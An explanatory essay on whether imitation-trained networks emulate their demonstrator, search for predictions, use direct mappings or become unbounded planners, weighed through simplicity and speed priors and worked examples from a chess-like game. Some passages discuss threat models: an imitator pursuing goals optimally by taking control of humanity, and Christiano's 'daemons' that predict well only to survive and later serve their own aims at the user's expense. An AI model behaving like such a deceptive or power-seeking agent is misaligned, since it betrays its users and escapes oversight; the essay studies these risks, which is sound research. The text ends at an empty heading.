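# Does imitation training favor emulating the demonstrator or searching for the most accurate prediction?

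## What could a network trained to imitate be doing inside?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to reproduce a demonstrator's behavior from recorded examples. The demonstrator may be a person, a computer program, or a person working with AI assistance. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation among the uses of imitation learning. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators, although people rarely describe either as imitation. Large language models also start out by imitating people, learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote.

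Imitation training measures how closely a network's outputs match the demonstrator's, not how the network produces them. A network could match a chess player by reproducing the player's reasoning, by estimating which move such a player would probably make, or by applying many associations between positions and moves. Networks using these different methods could earn the same training score and still behave differently in a new situation. AI safety researchers disagree about which method training tends to produce.

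### How imitation training works

The demonstrator meets a situation $x$ and takes an action $a$. For a game player, $x$ is the position on the board and $a$ is a move; for a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next word. The dataset consists of many such pairs. Foster and colleagues stress that their theory allows any demonstrator, even an unskilled one.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. Given $x$, it outputs a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ for every possible action. The imitation loss is the penalty for giving low probability to what the demonstrator did. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for $N$ examples is

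$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i).$$

The penalty for an example is about 0.11 if the network gave probability 0.9 to the move the player made, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

Many demonstrators are not fully predictable. Suppose that in situation $x$ the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x)$. The expected penalty then splits into two parts:

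$$-\sum_a p(a \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the demonstrator's unpredictability, which no network can reduce. If a player tosses a coin to choose between two equally good moves, even a perfect imitator has a loss of 0.69 each time. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the demonstrator's probabilities and the network's, and is zero only when they are equal. Neither part depends on how the network computed its probabilities.

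Gradient descent fits the network by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many times. The last stage of the network usually turns a raw score for each action into probabilities that sum to one. With cross-entropy, each step raises the score of the action the demonstrator took and lowers every other action's score in proportion to that action's current probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that these other actions lose probability only because the total is fixed; the loss contains no separate penalty for them.

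What such a network does inside matters most for a proposal to supervise AI on tasks too hard for one person to judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a human expert split a hard question into subquestions, give these to copies of the current model, and combine the answers. This assisted overseer is slow, so the developers train the model to reproduce its answers directly, a step known as distillation, then give the human copies of the improved model and repeat the cycle. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls the purely imitative version "imitative amplification" and explains the hope that all the optimization should come from humans, since in the limit the overseer consists entirely of them. A model that reproduced the overseer's answers by some other kind of reasoning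 would undercut that hope, even if every answer in training matched.

### Four procedures

Emulation is a learned procedure that carries out the demonstrator's reasoning steps, including their limits and habits. The training data usually omit those steps. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), for example, the demonstrator is a local search program that looks for good orderings of a set of jobs. The network learns from the finished orderings, one job at a time. To emulate the program, it would have to infer the search steps from those orderings alone.

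A network doing prediction search generates candidate outputs, or candidate explanations of the demonstrator's behavior, and chooses among them by estimating how well each predicts the demonstrator.

A direct mapping is a set of learned patterns and heuristics that goes from input to output without emulating steps or comparing candidates. Christiano and colleagues expected distillation to produce something at least partly like this. They wrote that the procedure the model learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training" and may include heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. In their experiments, a hand-written program stood in for the human and split up five kinds of toy problem, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point graph. The model learned to answer the undivided problems. They measured how well it answered, which did not test their expectation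 about its inner procedure.

The idealized planner pursues the demonstrator's apparent goal without the demonstrator's limits. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a flexible model biased toward simple solutions should learn to approximate the planning behind the human decisions it imitates. For example, a person may plan only a certain number of steps ahead, while the model learns a version of the same planning without that limit. Krueger was unsure how much such errors mattered and allowed that they might be harmless.

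The idealized planner conflicts with a common view of imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, holds that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as its demonstrator. Hubinger argues that, at least in amplification, a model could become stronger than the overseer it imitates if it compresses what the overseer does. The loss limits the model to the demonstrator's level only in situations that the data cover. There, playing better than the demonstrator means failing to match the demonstrator, which the loss penalizes.

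Emulation and prediction search are easy to confuse because both may involve search. If the demonstrator searches over moves, an emulating network does too, rating them by the demonstrator's standard, such as material won or lost. A prediction search rates each candidate by the chance that the demonstrator would choose it. Prediction search would arise because it lowers the loss, so it could appear even in a network that imitates someone who never searches. Gradient descent also searches for low loss, but it runs outside the network and ends with training, and the trained network may contain no search of either kind.

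### A player who never retreats

A simple game player makes the differences concrete. In every position this player picks three moves to consider, never a retreat, and imagines three replies to each, which gives nine positions. In each of the nine the player counts pieces, own minus opponent's, relative to the count now. The player assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and makes the move whose worst case is least bad. One such calculation might look like this:

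| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

The player chooses B. Suppose first that this is a familiar kind of position, where no retreat beats B and looking further ahead would not change the choice. An emulating network builds the nine positions, counts, compares the worst cases and outputs B. A prediction search might run through the legal moves and rate B as this player's most likely move, or it might first settle on an explanation of the player ("counts pieces, looks one reply ahead") and derive B from that. A direct mapping outputs B because features of the position resemble those of earlier positions where the player made similar moves. The idealized planner examines every legal move, perhaps many replies deep, and also finds B best. All four arrive at B and have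 the same imitation loss.

Suppose the board now allows a retreat that loses nothing, however the opponent replies. The player's nine positions and their counts stay the same, and the player still chooses B.

The emulating network also outputs B, because the retreat never enters its list. The idealized planner retreats. A direct mapping's output depends on which learned patterns the new position triggers. It is unlikely to be a retreat, since no training example ended in one, but it might well be A or C. Prediction search is the most sensitive to what the records contained. If they included positions where a retreat was best but the player did not retreat, the explanation "counts pieces and never retreats" fits better than its rivals, and the search outputs B. If they included no such positions, that explanation fits exactly as well as "counts pieces", so the search should divide its probability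 between B and the retreat.

A retreat position therefore exposes the idealized planner, but it may not distinguish emulation from a well-informed prediction search. Information that the player never had can distinguish them more reliably. Suppose that the player sometimes miscounts, and that each game record opens with the final result. Lost games will contain more miscounts than won ones, so the result helps to predict the next move, although the player could not have known it at the time. A prediction search can use this clue, but emulation has no step that would use it, because the player's reasoning had none. However, a network that responds to the clue is not necessarily searching, since a direct mapping could learn the same correlation.

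### Which comes first, the imitation or the optimization?

In a 2022 online discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the contrast in terms of cause and effect. An optimizer, meaning a process that looks for whatever scores best by some standard, can be upstream of the imitation and produce it, as in prediction search. It can also be downstream, in which case the network optimizes only because it imitates something that does. For example, a network that emulates the game player compares worst cases because the player does. Christiano thought that in the language models of the time, optimization looked downstream of imitation, and he did not claim to know when that might change.

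Emulating an optimizer differs from searching for the most accurate prediction, even if both are forms of optimization, because they optimize for different things. The emulating network optimizes for piece count, applied to three moves and nine positions, while the prediction search optimizes for agreement with the player. If the prediction search were more capable, it would forecast the player's blunders more accurately. A more capable search by piece count would stop making those blunders, so it would no longer be emulating the player. It would be moving toward the idealized planner, which got its goal from imitation but no longer has the limits that came with it.

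Christiano added that most outcomes are messier than either extreme. For example, a network might use a direct mapping to propose three plausible moves and then count pieces as the player does. Or a prediction search might include the player's nine-position calculation among its candidate explanations and run it whenever it fits. The four procedures are better understood as methods a network can combine than as categories every network must fit.

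### What the loss leaves undecided

More data constrains behavior. Foster and colleagues state a guarantee for training with this loss when the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies (rules for acting) that includes the demonstrator's own. After $n$ recorded runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the imitator's runs and the demonstrator's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. But rare situations contribute little to that distance, and the bound applies only to the distribution of situations and actions, so it does not constrain the computation behind the actions.

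Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) show in *Entropy Regularization* that two policies can give identical probability to every recorded demonstration but spread the remaining probability differently over incorrect answers. Networks can also differ inside even when their outputs match. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a small network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain whose outputs follow the same law at a chosen delay. The two networks can't be distinguished by any number of input-output trials at that delay, but they can be distinguished by recording from a single interior unit, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

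Examining a network's internals does not always show which algorithm it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of methods for reverse-engineering networks, found several different algorithms consistent with the internal activity of the same network. That is some reason for caution about any claim that a network emulates or searches, including claims about networks that researchers have since reverse-engineered. The difference between emulating and searching can still matter in practice. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying networks throughout training, points to settings where the high-level mechanism varies widely and behavior in edge cases varies with it. A position where a retreat is best is one such edge case.

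When several solutions fit the data, inductive bias is whatever leads a training method to one rather than another. It can come from the network's architecture, the random starting values, the size of the training steps, or an explicit penalty on large parameters. Gradient descent also contributes. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, but the path training takes depends on how each parameter affects those outputs, and therefore on the computation already in place.

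Suppose that one in a thousand of the game player's recorded positions is a retreat position, and that the idealized planner gives the player's actual move a probability of 0.01 there. The planner's log loss is then 4.6 nats at each retreat position, which adds 0.0046 nats per position when averaged over the whole dataset. This is a small but real disadvantage against emulation, and a network with limited capacity may have larger errors to remove first. If the records contain no retreat positions, the disadvantage is zero, and inductive bias alone determines which of the two the network learns.

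Hubinger wrote in 2020 that researchers did not understand the inductive biases of their models very well. Those biases could favor either the idealized planner or the player's own procedure. The planner may be shorter to describe because it needs no rule that excludes retreats, but the player's procedure takes less computation because it stops after nine positions.

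## Which solution has the shortest description?

A simplicity prior favors the solution that takes the fewest bits to write down. Applying it to the four procedures requires measuring the length of each description and deciding how much extra length to accept for a better fit to the data.

### Measuring a description

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ of zeros and ones as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to 10,000 bits, because fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. The complexity of a way of playing a game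 is the length of the shortest program that takes a position and returns the probability of each move.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a string's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant does not grow with the string, so it hardly matters for very long strings, but it can be much larger than the differences between short ones. They warn that an exact number for the complexity of a single object means little. No program can compute $K$ in general, either. A figure such as 15 bits for one rule of play is therefore only an illustration.

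### From length to probability

The simplicity prior gives a policy $\pi$ the weight $2^{-K(\pi)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives this rule by treating all programs of some large length $\ell$ as equally probable. A solution that needs only $k$ bits leaves $\ell - k$ bits free, which can be filled in $2^{\ell-k}$ ways, so it accounts for $2^{-k}$ of the programs. No computable solution gets a weight of zero, so enough evidence can outweigh the penalty on even a very long one.

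The evidence enters by multiplication. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, write the weight of a policy, after an imitator has watched the demonstrator, as its prior weight times the probabilities it gave to everything the demonstrator did:

$$w(\pi \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(\pi)} \prod_{i} \pi(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

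$$-\log_2 w(\pi \mid \text{data}) = K(\pi) + \sum_i -\log_2 \pi(a_i \mid x_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The sum over examples is the imitation loss, totaled instead of averaged and measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). The policy with the smallest total of description length and loss gets the greatest weight. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald reaches the same total by treating learning as compression. The best hypothesis gives the shortest message when the message must first describe the hypothesis and then use it to describe the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) applies this to neural networks, where the first part lists the parameters, and any bits added there must shorten the second part by at least as many.

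In the sum of description length and loss, a procedure's description length is counted once, while its loss accumulates with every example. A longer procedure that predicts slightly better will therefore eventually have the lower total, provided that it keeps predicting better on further examples. Arguments from simplicity depend on gradient descent roughly minimizing this total, which is an empirical question.

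### What each procedure has to store

For the game player who never retreats, the four descriptions would look roughly like this:

| Procedure | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| Emulation | The rules of the game; how the player picks three moves and three replies; the ban on retreats; the piece count; the choice of the least bad worst case |
| Prediction search | A way to generate candidates; a model of the player that scores them; an instruction to keep the best |
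| Direct mapping | A list of patterns, with the moves that each makes more or less likely |
| Idealized planner | The rules of the game; the piece count; a general method of looking ahead |

The planner's list looks shortest because it leaves out the ban on retreats and the player's habits in picking which moves to consider. Omitting the habits probably shortens it more.

The other descriptions can only get so short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's policy into a reward function, which states what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They argue that no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself, because adding a brief instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a full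 description of the policy. The same reasoning applies to emulation, prediction search and direct mapping. Any of them that matches the player in every position needs at least as many bits as the shortest description of the player's policy. A shorter procedure has to play differently in some position, as the idealized planner does.

For human demonstrators the gap could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number (the last digits of a person's social security number) changes how much the person will pay for something. To reproduce anchoring, an emulation would need to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would need similar detail for overconfidence, bad planning estimates and many other biases, and would mispredict without it.

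### The cost of a model of the demonstrator

The instruction "find the move the player is most likely to make" is short, but a prediction search also needs a way to rate the candidate moves. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions, the reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest reward. This is about the simplest prediction search possible. The planner is only a loop that remembers the best action so far, but writing down the reward function requires a description of the policy. The search therefore contains a complete model of the player plus a loop, so it is slightly longer than the model alone.

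The description can be shorter only if the network can derive the model from other information it already stores, instead of storing the model itself. Conditional complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when $y$ is available as an extra input. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a world that repeats one long, complicated sequence forever. The world's description is long from scratch but very short given a copy of the sequence. Likewise, a network that has learned how beginners usually play needs fewer bits to specify one particular beginner.

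However, emulation can use the same knowledge. Suppose it takes 200 bits to specify the player without prior knowledge and 40 bits given general knowledge of beginners. An emulating network can store the 40 bits and reconstruct the player's rules from them without comparing candidates. Prediction search has an advantage only if it can get those 40 bits without storing them. It could infer them from earlier moves in the same game, which are part of the input and contain evidence about who is playing. If the instructions for comparing possible players take 30 bits, the search has a description 10 bits shorter. But once the network has identified the player, it may run that player's rules, which makes the procedure a mixture of prediction search and emulation.

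*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) is a working example of this kind of derivation. The method starts from a model of the environment and of what a person is trying to achieve, calculates a distribution over the policies the person might follow, and narrows it as the person acts. With this general knowledge and observations from a single episode of less than three minutes, it predicted people about as well as an imitation model trained on far more data. The result leaves open whether the derived model is also shorter, because the researchers measured predictive power, and whether imitation training would find it, because they designed the inference themselves. Deriving a person's behavior in full would take much more knowledge, and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has argued that the outcome depends on whether the model is large enough to represent a brain.

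### Storing a search instead of its results

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for outputs that score well by some internal objective. They argue that, from the point of view of training, a mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of whatever policy it ends up following, because it stores a method for finding good actions rather than the actions themselves.

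In their example, a network must output a path through one long maze. If the route has 1,000 junctions with two choices at each, listing the turns takes up to 1,000 bits. A program that can find a way through any maze might take 300 bits. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce this general solver even though it only ever used one maze. The solver can be shorter because the maze's layout is part of the input, so it can compute the turns instead of storing them.

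Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when the details of a task vary widely but one high-level strategy works throughout. For example, Go, chess and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, and a tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all of them. By contrast, a network trained to reproduce random labels has no pattern to compress.

For imitation, this argument counts mainly against direct mapping. If a position in the game allows about 30 moves, a list of the player's choices in a million positions takes about 5 million bits, while the player's procedure might fit into a few hundred bits. A direct mapping that groups positions into patterns would be much shorter than the list, but every exception to a pattern adds to its length. The argument has less force for the parts of a person's behavior that follow no compact rule, such as arbitrary habits. These resemble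 the random labels, and any accurate imitator must store them.

The argument does not determine which search the network would store. Emulation of the game player contains a search over nine positions, and the idealized planner contains a wider one. In the maze, the objective of reaching the exit has a short description, but a prediction search has the objective of agreeing with this particular player, which takes longer to describe for the reasons given above. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting a human decision may require a process similar to human judgment, and that a system able to reason about optimizers could reuse the same method to optimize. The first suggestion favors emulation, while the second implies that the idealized planner would add little to the description, since a network that has stored a planning method to model people already has most of what the planner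 needs.

### Planning without the limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger worries that a model with a simplicity prior would learn the planning behind human decisions, but not exactly the right version of it, so its planning may serve somewhat different ends. Krueger considers such a planner dangerous because it would be likely to adopt instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal.

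Besides the planning horizon, the model could also lose a bound on utility, which limits how good an outcome can be. For example, a person might want a comfortable income and not care about money beyond that, while the model learns that more money is always better. Leaving out the horizon or the bound seems simpler because there is one less thing to specify.

In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger traced the core of the argument to an intuition that simplicity priors favor something like a planning process over something like a lookup table. This preference follows from the compression argument, but Krueger's conclusion also requires an unlimited planning process to be shorter than a limited one, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A program that looks exactly one reply ahead can consist of two nested loops, whereas a program that looks ahead indefinitely has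 to call itself repeatedly and detect the end of the game. Even the ban on retreats could shorten the program if forward moves are easier to generate than all legal moves. But the ban lengthens a program that needs the full list of legal moves anyway, for example because the player's opponents do retreat.

Krueger gave several reasons for doubt. People may base their decisions on information the model lacks, in which case the model may find a very different solution. Developers could also restrict the kinds of model they train in order to rule out planning.

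### Cohen and Hutter's replies

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter answer a strong form of the argument, in which the imitator concludes that some of the human actions it has seen are best described as the optimal way to accomplish a goal. It would then pursue that goal optimally in similar contexts, which would typically mean taking control of humanity and directing all available resources to the goal.

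One reply is that a predictor has to model the whole dataset. Even if every recorded action in a few contexts happened to be optimal, people's actions in the other contexts reflected the limits of human reasoning, so the model needs a description of that reasoning to predict them. A model that used optimal planning in the few contexts and human reasoning everywhere else would have to store both, along with instructions for when to switch, which takes a longer description than human reasoning alone. This is a good answer when the rest of the dataset shows the relevant limits. It doesn't help with a limit that appears nowhere in the dataset, because human reasoning without that limit would fit the data equally well.

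The reply also would not apply to a dataset in which every action was optimal. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge this, but doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, since people generally cannot recognize which actions are optimal. Their doubt seems right for broad collections of human behavior, but in a narrow domain such a dataset could arise by accident. For example, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the complete records of a careful player may contain no mistakes.

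Cohen and Hutter also argue that human and optimal action are easy to tell apart. People sometimes make great efforts, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper or making ever smaller computer chips, but nobody has first taken over the world to guarantee success. A hypothesis that people plan optimally in that way would mispredict almost every record of human behavior. They think Krueger's argument depends on "competence" meaning sensible goal-directed behavior when the model is fitting the data and total control when it acts.

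How well this works depends on the planner. A planner that could find a route to total control from an ordinary starting point would have behaved visibly unlike a person throughout the data, so ordinary records are enough to exclude it. A planner only a little better than the person differs from the person much less often, so it is harder to exclude. The records are also weak evidence about opportunities that people did not have. The game player's failure to retreat is informative only in positions where retreating was the best move. Likewise, the fact that people did not seize power is weak evidence if they had no chance to do so.

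Finally, Cohen and Hutter consider the idea, which they are careful not to attribute to Krueger, that a network would settle on the wrong procedure because it is so close to the right one. They answer that a loss function scores each explanation on its own predictions, not on those of similar explanations, so an advanced learner will probably make the small edit that leads to the better explanation. But if adding "never retreat" changes no prediction on the training data, the loss doesn't favor adding it, and a simplicity prior favors leaving it out. Even when the data do distinguish the two procedures, a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits, so stopping the training early could leave it without them.

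### The retreat rule in bits

We can use the game to calculate how much data is enough. If removing the ban on retreats from the player's procedure shortens its description by 15 bits, the simplicity prior gives the version without the ban $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times as much weight as the original.

Suppose also that the ban matters in 1 position in 100, and that in each of those positions the version without it gives the player's actual move a probability 32 times lower, a loss of 5 bits. That version then loses an average of $5/100 = 0.05$ bits per example, so its 15-bit saving is gone after $15/0.05 = 300$ examples.

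| Examples | Expected positions where the ban matters | Expected extra loss without the ban (bits) | Odds, without the ban : with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32,768 : 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 1,024 : 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 32 : 1 |
| 300 | 3 | 15 | 1 : 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 1 : 32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 1 : 34 billion |

Three retreat positions cancel the whole advantage, and the other 297 examples don't affect the comparison. Chance therefore matters in small datasets. A random sample of 300 positions has a 5% probability of containing no retreat positions and a 42% probability of containing fewer than three.

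In general, if dropping a rule saves $S$ bits, the rule matters in a fraction $f$ of examples, and each miss costs $c$ bits, the saving lasts for about

$$n = \frac{S}{f\,c}$$

examples. If the ban mattered in only 1 position in 10,000, the number would rise to 30,000. If leaving out all of a person's limits saved 15,000 bits, with the original rate and cost of misses, it would be 300,000. Large training sets far exceed these figures, so a preference for short descriptions should rarely be enough to remove a limit that the data show even occasionally. Real training may not exchange bits of description for bits of loss one for one, which would change the numbers but not the role of $f$.

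### If no position exposes the rule

When $f$ is zero, the two versions give the same probability to every recorded move, so the odds stay at 32,768 to 1 no matter how many examples there are.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning in a general proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. For any hypothesis about a demonstrator, they construct a second one that behaves identically until some event and differently afterwards. If the second hypothesis is $\Delta$ bits longer, its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. The ratio of their weights stays the same until the event, because until then they make identical predictions. In this construction the strange behavior needs extra bits, so it keeps only a small share of the weight. They worry that later training that rewards the model for results could exploit that small share. Krueger's case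 is worse for the imitator, because the unwanted behavior is the shorter hypothesis and starts with nearly all the weight.

An ideal Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of both versions according to their weights. If the version with the ban gives the player's move a probability of 100%, the imitator gives that move a probability of only 3% in the first retreat position. If it updates on the player's move each time, the probability is still 3% in the second such position, then 6% in the third, 52% in the fourth and 97% in the fifth. Its total extra loss over all these positions is 15 bits, which equals the length of the rule it had to learn. Averaged over a large dataset, this loss would be too small to notice. But if the first retreat position comes after training has ended, the imitator doesn't update and keeps giving the player's move a probability of 3%.

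Collecting more data shrinks the problem very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest kind of event that has not yet happened grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the data always leave out some fairly simple situations. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

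An imitator could instead ask the demonstrator for help in such a situation. In a 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to decide. In the first retreat position, the version without the ban gives the player's move a probability of about 3%, and the version with the ban gives a retreat zero. If the imitator counts both versions as plausible, it acts alone with a probability of 3% and asks the player with a probability of 97%. This requires it to count as plausible a model with about 1/32,769 of the weight. In the paper's toy example, with about half a million possible demonstrators, the imitator asked for help in roughly 490 of 32,768 time steps. Ordinary imitation training doesn't include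 asking for help, and a network that had learned the shorter version would retreat.

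## Which solution is cheapest to run?

Description length does not measure running time. Two 300-bit programs are equally simple even if one answers in a millisecond and the other takes a thousand years. The four procedures may rank differently if training favors less computation as well as shorter descriptions, or if a network can do only a little computation.

### Putting a price on time

A speed prior favors solutions that need little computation, although the standard versions also take length into account. They build on a measure named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a program $p$ that produces the output $x$ in $t(p,x)$ steps, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give Levin's cost as

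$$|p| + \log_2 t(p,x),$$

where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The formula describes how long it takes to find a program by trying all of them in rounds. In round $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets. A program first produces its output in the round equal to its Levin cost, rounded up.

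To get a prior, Filan and colleagues take every program that produces $x$, divide its weight under the simplicity prior by its running time, and add up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan and colleagues prove that it equals, up to a constant factor, the same sum with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$, so a program can run four times as long for each bit it saves and keep the same weight. Despite the name, both priors penalize length much more heavily than time. A program that runs a thousand times longer than another gets the same weight if it is 10 bits shorter, or 5 bits shorter under Schmidhuber's version.

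Penalizing time in this way need not reduce accuracy much. If a program generates a sequence without randomness, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length, a predictor based on the new prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of that length. Calculating the prior takes far too long for practical training, so it is at most an idealized model of what a training method might favor.

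Minimal circuit size penalizes computation more severely. A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates, such as AND and NOT, connected without loops, and its size is the number of gates. A circuit needs new gates each time a program would repeat the same lines, and it needs gates for an entire stored table even if a program would read only one entry. Circuit size therefore grows with the amount of stored information as well as the number of steps. Unlike a network's fixed number of layers, it does not limit how many gates can follow one another.

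### Nine positions or 27?

A network that emulates the player who never retreats builds and counts nine positions. A prediction search could take the same three candidate moves and run its model of the player once for each, to check whether the player would choose that move. Each run covers nine positions, so the search evaluates 27.

The difference in Levin's measure is $\log_2 27 - \log_2 9 = \log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. It stays the same however large the dataset is, because a million examples multiply both running times by a million. A circuit for the search, however, needs about three times as many gates. The idealized planner needs even more computation. If every position allows 30 moves, looking at each move and each reply means evaluating 900 positions, and looking two moves further ahead means evaluating 810,000.

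| Procedure | Positions evaluated | Extra Levin cost from running time (bits) | Circuit size, relative to emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction search, three runs of the model | 27 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Idealized planner, two moves deep | 900 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Idealized planner, four moves deep | 810,000 | 16.5 | 90,000 |

If omitting the player's limits makes the planner's description 15 bits shorter, Levin complexity still favors the planner that looks two moves ahead over emulation, by 8.4 bits, but it favors emulation over the planner that looks four moves ahead, by 1.5 bits. Circuit size favors emulation over both planners by a wide margin. A strong enough penalty on computation can therefore preserve the demonstrator's limits even where they don't show in the data, as long as the limits reduce computation. The ban on retreats might not reduce it, because a version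 of the player that considers three moves of any kind also evaluates nine positions.

Removing redundant computation tends to turn this kind of prediction search into emulation. Running the same model three times is redundant because every run gives the same answer. The search could instead run the model once and compare each candidate with the result, which takes nine evaluations and three quick comparisons. But the comparisons are also unnecessary, because the network could output the model's answer directly, which would be emulation.

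Prediction search can be cheaper if it rates moves without running the player's reasoning. Let $k$ be the number of candidates and $s$ the cost of rating one, measured in position evaluations. The search costs less than emulation when

$$k\,s < 9.$$

For search to take less compute than emulation, each rating must take less than three position evaluations if there are three candidates, and less than 0.3 if all 30 legal moves are candidates. A crude rule, such as "this player likes captures and moves near the center", might take 0.1. The whole search would then take as much compute as three evaluations, a third of what emulation takes, which is the exact reverse of the original ratio.

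But a crude rule probably predicts less well. If it loses an extra 0.01 bits per example, that loss cancels its 1.6-bit advantage under Levin's measure after about 160 examples. Circuit size has no built-in way to weigh computation against accuracy, so the usual approach is to set a required accuracy and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it.

A direct mapping may take less computation than both, because it doesn't have to build any future positions. If building and counting one position takes 1,000 gates, emulation takes about 9,000, while a mapping with 50 patterns of 100 gates each takes 5,000. Higher required accuracy means more patterns to cover the exceptions, and at 90 patterns the mapping takes as many gates as emulation. A complete table of positions and moves is the extreme case of such a mapping. Looking up an entry is very fast, but the million-position list from the previous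 section takes about 5 million bits, which makes Levin's cost far too high, and a circuit would need gates for every entry.

### Could the smallest predictor have its own aims?

A penalty on computation might also remove a more worrying kind of redundancy. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano considers searching for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might return what he calls a daemon, an agent with its own aims that is motivated to predict well, perhaps because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it might produce outputs that serve its aims at the user's expense.

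Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method with a simplicity prior and unlimited computation. He suspected that they would not be a problem if the search selected only for computational efficiency. As a test case, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that predicts his behavior to some level of accuracy could be a daemon.

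His intuition was that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. A daemon has to reason about whether to predict well, and throughout the search it keeps concluding that it should. If we replace that reasoning with a fixed "yes", the circuit predicts just as well with fewer gates, and it can never reach a different conclusion later. For example, if predicting the game player takes 9,000 gates and deciding whether to do so takes 500, the daemon needs 9,500 gates, while a 9,000-gate circuit predicts just as well.

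This intuition is hard to prove. The obvious strategy is to describe a procedure that removes the unnecessary part of any daemon. But the parts of a circuit can be entangled, and a daemon could even be cryptographically scrambled, so that no efficient procedure would find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, so a proof would have to show that it exists without an efficient way to construct it. Christiano did not consider the question very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods also have a strong simplicity prior, but he thought answering it would help with similar, more important problems.

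Cohen and Hutter make a related argument about trained networks. During training, the only useful thing such an agent can do is approve the output of the part of the network that imitates the demonstrator. A constant could do that equally well, and the agent's parameters would be more useful for identifying exceptions, so they expect training to replace the agent with a constant. They don't consider this argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the architecture. If the agent and the imitator share parameters, it is harder to remove one without affecting the other.

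### A cheap search need not find a cheap policy

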